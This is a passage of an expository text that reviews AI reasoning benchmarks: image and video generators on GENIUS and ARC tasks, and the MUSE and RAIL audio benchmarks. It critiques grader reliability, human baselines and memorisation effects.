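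Five people also rated 100 of the pictures, and their scores correlated with Gemini's at about 0.96. A second AI grader, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, ranked the models in almost the same order but was much stricter. It lowered Nano Banana Pro's overall score from 57.2 to 48.4, and its score on rules that contradict common sense from 53 to 28. The test seems to be a reasonable way to rank generators, but it gives only a rough idea of how often they succeed.

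### Misunderstanding or bad drawing?

In its abstract, the GENIUS paper attributes the failures to poor comprehension of the context, but in its analysis it attributes them mainly to difficulty carrying out a rule the model has understood.

Each explanation has experimental support. In one experiment, hints written by people raised scores substantially, and more for Nano Banana Pro than for Bagel. This suggests that Nano Banana Pro could draw many of the pictures when it had help working out what to draw. In the other experiment, models answered multiple-choice questions about what the correct picture should look like. They often chose the right description but then failed to draw it.

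The second experiment probably overstates how well the models understood. A model that couldn't produce the right description might still pick it from four options by ruling out the others, as people do with Raven's matrices. The results with hints are also ambiguous, because the hints may have supplied details that helped with the drawing. Weak understanding and weak drawing probably both contribute, and weak drawing seems to hold Bagel back more.

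### Turning an ARC task into a video

ARC grids are a better test case for generators because each task has one exact answer. In *From Generation to Generalization*, Acuaviva, Davtyan and colleagues (2025) say they were the first to apply video generators to ARC. They used CogVideoX1.5, a five-billion-parameter model that takes a starting picture and generates the frames that follow.

They turned each demonstration pair into a nine-frame clip that shows the input grid, then switches abruptly to the output halfway through. For the odd-one-out task in the first chapter, one clip would show a red square and two blue ones, then only the red one. The other would show yellow, green and yellow squares, then only the green one.

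In a form of test-time training, the researchers trained a small set of additional weights on the clips for each task and left the original model unchanged. They then gave the model the test input, here two orange squares and a grey one, as the opening frame, and it generated the rest of the clip. A program converted the last frame back into a grid.

The model solved 16.75% of the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1, with two attempts per test input and only exact answers counted. Acuaviva and colleagues quote 9% for GPT-4o and 21% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each with one attempt. The result is impressive for a model that had not trained on anything like ARC before it saw the demonstration pairs. *Rethinking Visual Intelligence* (2025) also compares a video model with a language model that reads the grids as text, and attributes the video model's results to what it had learned about spatial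 structure.

Some of the failed answers had only one wrong cell, and the researchers noticed that colours shifted in the generated frames. Exact scoring is hard on a system that draws its answers. If a generator gets each cell right 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, it will complete a ten-by-ten grid perfectly only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per cell, it will do so 90% of the time.

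But a single wrong cell can also come from a slightly wrong rule, so near misses don't prove that the model understood the task. The colour shifts are easier to fix because they were consistent between the training and test examples, so a program could learn to correct them. Hu and colleagues avoided the problem in Vision ARC, which outputs colour codes instead of an image.

### Generators that see the whole task

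*MMGR* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) tested generators without extra training. Each model received the demonstrations and the test grid together and had to produce the answer as an image or a video. The test includes 456 ARC tasks, 381 from the public training set of ARC-AGI-1 and 75 from ARC-AGI-2.

| Model | Produces | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | Image | 28.07% |
| GPT-image-1.5 | Image | 12.72% |
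| Sora-2 | Video | 11.67% |
| Nano Banana | Image | 8.15% |
| Veo-3 | Video | 4.80% |
| Qwen-image | Image | 2.15% |
| Wan-2.2 | Video | 0.15% |
| GPT-4o-image | Image | 0% |

These scores are very low for the time. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% on hidden ARC-AGI-1 tasks in December 2025, and most of the tasks in this test had been online with their solutions since 2019.

Sora-2's overall score is uncertain. It is 11.67% in the table, but a more detailed breakdown works out to about 17%, with Sora-2 solving 20.18% of the ARC-AGI-1 tasks and 1.33% of the ARC-AGI-2 tasks (one out of 75). Cai and colleagues explain that the breakdown comes from an earlier run. They interpret the lower score on ARC-AGI-2 as a sign that Sora-2 relied on memorised patterns. That is possible, but the ARC-AGI-2 tasks are also harder, and language models did worse on them too.

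Video models had an additional problem, because the demonstrations were part of the picture they were animating. In some of Veo-3's clips, the demonstration grids changed colour or gradually disappeared. This can't happen in Acuaviva and colleagues' method, because its answer clips never contain the demonstrations.

### Did the generators find the rule?

To analyse the failures, Cai and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro judge separately whether a generator had recognised the pattern, kept the grid intact and used the right colours. Sora-2 kept the grid intact in up to 95% of cases and recognised the pattern in up to 72%, but got far fewer answers exactly right. Most models lost the largest share of their remaining answers at the colour step. The researchers conclude that the models can often recognise the rule but can't carry it out.

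The 72% is probably too high. Nobody asked Sora-2 to state a rule, so the grader had to guess from the video which rule the model had used. A picture can look roughly right even if it comes from a simpler rule than the intended one.

Nano Banana Pro's results also count against inexact drawing as the main explanation. The test sorts tasks into three levels of difficulty by features such as grid size and the number of colours and objects. Larger, busier grids should be harder to draw accurately, yet the model solved 30% to 31% of tasks at every level. It kept the grid intact in 86% of the easy tasks and 78% of the hard ones, so most of its failures must have had another cause, and missed rules seem to matter more for this model.

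Sora-2 did worse as the grids became more complex, scoring 22% on easy tasks and 11% on hard ones. Gemini judged that it had recognised the pattern in 76% of the easy tasks and 40% of the hard ones. Sora-2 may therefore have had trouble with both working out the rules and drawing the answers.

The reliability of these figures depends on the grader. On a sample of Veo-3's ARC videos, Gemini agreed with human graders 94.9% of the time. But Veo-3 fails about 95% of the tasks, so a grader that rejected every video would have agreed with the humans about as often. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the many failures raise the agreement rate.

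The same benchmark includes Sudoku puzzles, for which the researchers also used a program that reads the digits and checks them. On hard nine-by-nine puzzles, the AI grader accepted 7% of Sora-2's solutions and the program accepted none. On easy four-by-four puzzles, the AI grader accepted none of Nano Banana's solutions, while the program accepted 33%. The AI grader apparently accepted some wrong solutions and rejected some correct ones. A program could have checked the ARC answers too, by converting each picture back into a grid.

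Other researchers are more optimistic about video models. *Video Models Start to Solve Chess, Maze, Sudoku, Mental Rotation* (2025) reports tests of six generators, including Sora 2 and Veo 3.1, on 450 puzzles that include Raven's matrices, and argues that reasoning has emerged in such models. All of these results are for generators from 2025. Language models improved so much at ARC-AGI-2 in the following year that these scores are a poor guide to what the newest generators can do.

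### Ten questions about music

*The MUSE Benchmark*, from October 2025, has ten types of music question, with 20 items each. In the pitch-shift task, the listener hears two melodies, one of which may have been moved to a different pitch, and answers "same" or "different". Other tasks include naming an instrument, noticing an out-of-key note, and deciding whether the beats come in groups of three, four or five.

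None of these tasks requires the solver to find a new rule. The instructions explain what to listen for, and the examples show one case for each possible answer. The researchers gave two Gemini models different numbers of examples, from none to eight or nine, and analysed four tasks closely. More examples clearly helped on only one of the four, identifying the shape of a melody. In ARC, a solver can't find the rule without examples.

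The benchmark has unusually good human data, from 200 people recruited online and among university students. Six of them counted as expert musicians. These are the results for seven tasks:

| Task | Guessing | Gemini 2.5 Pro | All listeners | Expert musicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melody shape | 25% | 96.7% | 70.3% | 95.0% |
| Out-of-key note | 50% | 100% | 74.2% | 90.0% |
| Matching rhythms | 50% | 96.7% | 92.9% | 100% |
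| Pitch shift | 50% | 81.4% | 92.9% | 100% |
| Major or minor chord | 50% | 58.3% | 66.8% | 83.3% |
| Matching chord sequences | 50% | 66.7% | 60.9% | 85.0% |
| Grouping of beats | 33% | 46.7% | 43.9% | 73.3% |

The paper emphasises the gap between models and experts, but Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the average listener on eight of the ten tasks. The experts' scores are also imprecise. Each participant did half of the benchmark, so the six musicians together gave only about 60 answers per task.

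The other models did much worse. Audio Flamingo 3 scored exactly 50%, chance level, on all five tasks that compare two clips, though it received both clips joined into one recording. If it couldn't detect the differences between them, its score doesn't measure its ability to reason about those differences.

Asking the models to work step by step had mixed effects. It raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on pitch shifts from 81% to 98% but lowered its score on matching rhythms from 97% to 88%. The model could also reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning. In one task, it had to say which of two rhythms had more accents off the beat. It explained 37 correct answers by counting the off-beat notes, but the counts were right in only four of them.

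### Reasoning about voices and coughs

*RAIL* has a broader design. It is based on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a standard classification of human mental abilities that grew partly out of Cattell's work on fluid and crystallised ability. The benchmark divides hearing-related skills into five broad abilities and 32 narrower ones. Fluid reasoning is tested by 322 of its 5,306 items.

In one of the fluid-reasoning items, the task is to work out why five clips of speech belong together. The four options are that the speakers are in their thirties or forties, that they are female, that they sound fearful, and that they sound surprised. The correct answer is that they sound surprised.

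As in ARC, the solver has to find an unstated property that several examples share. But the property comes from a short list of familiar categories, such as age, sex and emotion, so a developer could train a model to recognise all of them. People from cultures that express surprise differently might also be at a disadvantage.

A related type of item, mentioned in an earlier chapter, asks for the rule by which clips count as expressing surprise. One option describes a sudden rise in pitch and volume, while the other three describe calm, slow or monotonous speech. A language model could probably choose the right option without hearing anything. Open-source models averaged 84% on this type of item and 48% on the type that asks what the clips have in common, as one would expect if many of the answers didn't depend on the sound. Running the test without the recordings would show how many items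 models can answer from the text alone.

Another group of items tells the solver what each sound means. For example, a male voice may mean "reverse the list" and a female voice "repeat each item". The starting list is apple, banana, pear, and the recording has a man speaking and then a woman:

| Step | List |
|---|---|
| Start | apple, banana, pear |
| Male voice: reverse | pear, banana, apple |
| Female voice: repeat each item | pear, pear, banana, banana, apple, apple |

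Other versions use a sniff, a cough and the clearing of a throat. These items resemble the invented symbols in GENIUS, in that their meanings are new and can't have been memorised, but the solver doesn't have to infer them. A small flaw in the example is that reversing the list and repeating its items gives the same result in either order, so a solver who confuses the order of the voices still gets the right answer.

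The designers tested 24 people on a sample of 20 items for each narrow ability:

| Ability | People | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a shared property or rule | 76.9% | 100% |
| Reasoning about quantities | 49.8% | 78.6% |
| Applying stated rules in sequence | 40.4% | 88.2% |
| Identifying individual speech sounds | 54.2% | 27.8% |

People could listen to each recording only once and had no easy way to write down intermediate steps, so their low scores on the list problems probably reflect poor memory more than poor reasoning. In the last row, by contrast, Gemini is far behind people at distinguishing basic speech sounds.

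*RAIL* also illustrates the risk of using existing recordings. Gemma-3n, a small model that scored 43% overall on the sample, got 95% on questions about machine sounds, while people got 42%. The paper suggests that the model had trained on those recordings.

### Checking answers and separating skills

Neither of the two audio benchmarks asks the solver to infer a rule from pairs of input and output sounds and then produce a new sound, as a task in ARC's form would. The other audio tests in earlier chapters also ask for answers in words or symbols, or offer a choice. Such answers are easier to grade than generated pictures, but solvers can guess or eliminate options.

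Written answers don't remove the problem entirely. *RAIL* reports scores both for exact matches and for answers that a language model judged to mean the same thing. On questions about hearing, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 43% on exact matches and 62% when a language model judged the meaning. The tone sequences in an earlier chapter avoid the problem by limiting the form of the answer.

It is harder with sound than with grids to tell whether a solver misperceived the material or missed the rule, because researchers can give any ARC task to a language model as numbers. Cai and colleagues compared text and image performance on mazes. Gemini 3 Pro solved 59% in text form, while the best image generator drew a correct path in only 9%. They did not report text scores for the ARC tasks, which would have helped show how much the generators lost by having to draw.

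Some audio tasks would allow the same check. In the list problem, the researcher could replace the recording with the words "male, female". The item about surprised speakers has no equivalent text version, because a transcript that labels each voice "surprised" gives away the answer. A list of each clip's pitch and loudness wouldn't give it away, but most people couldn't recognise surprise from those numbers.
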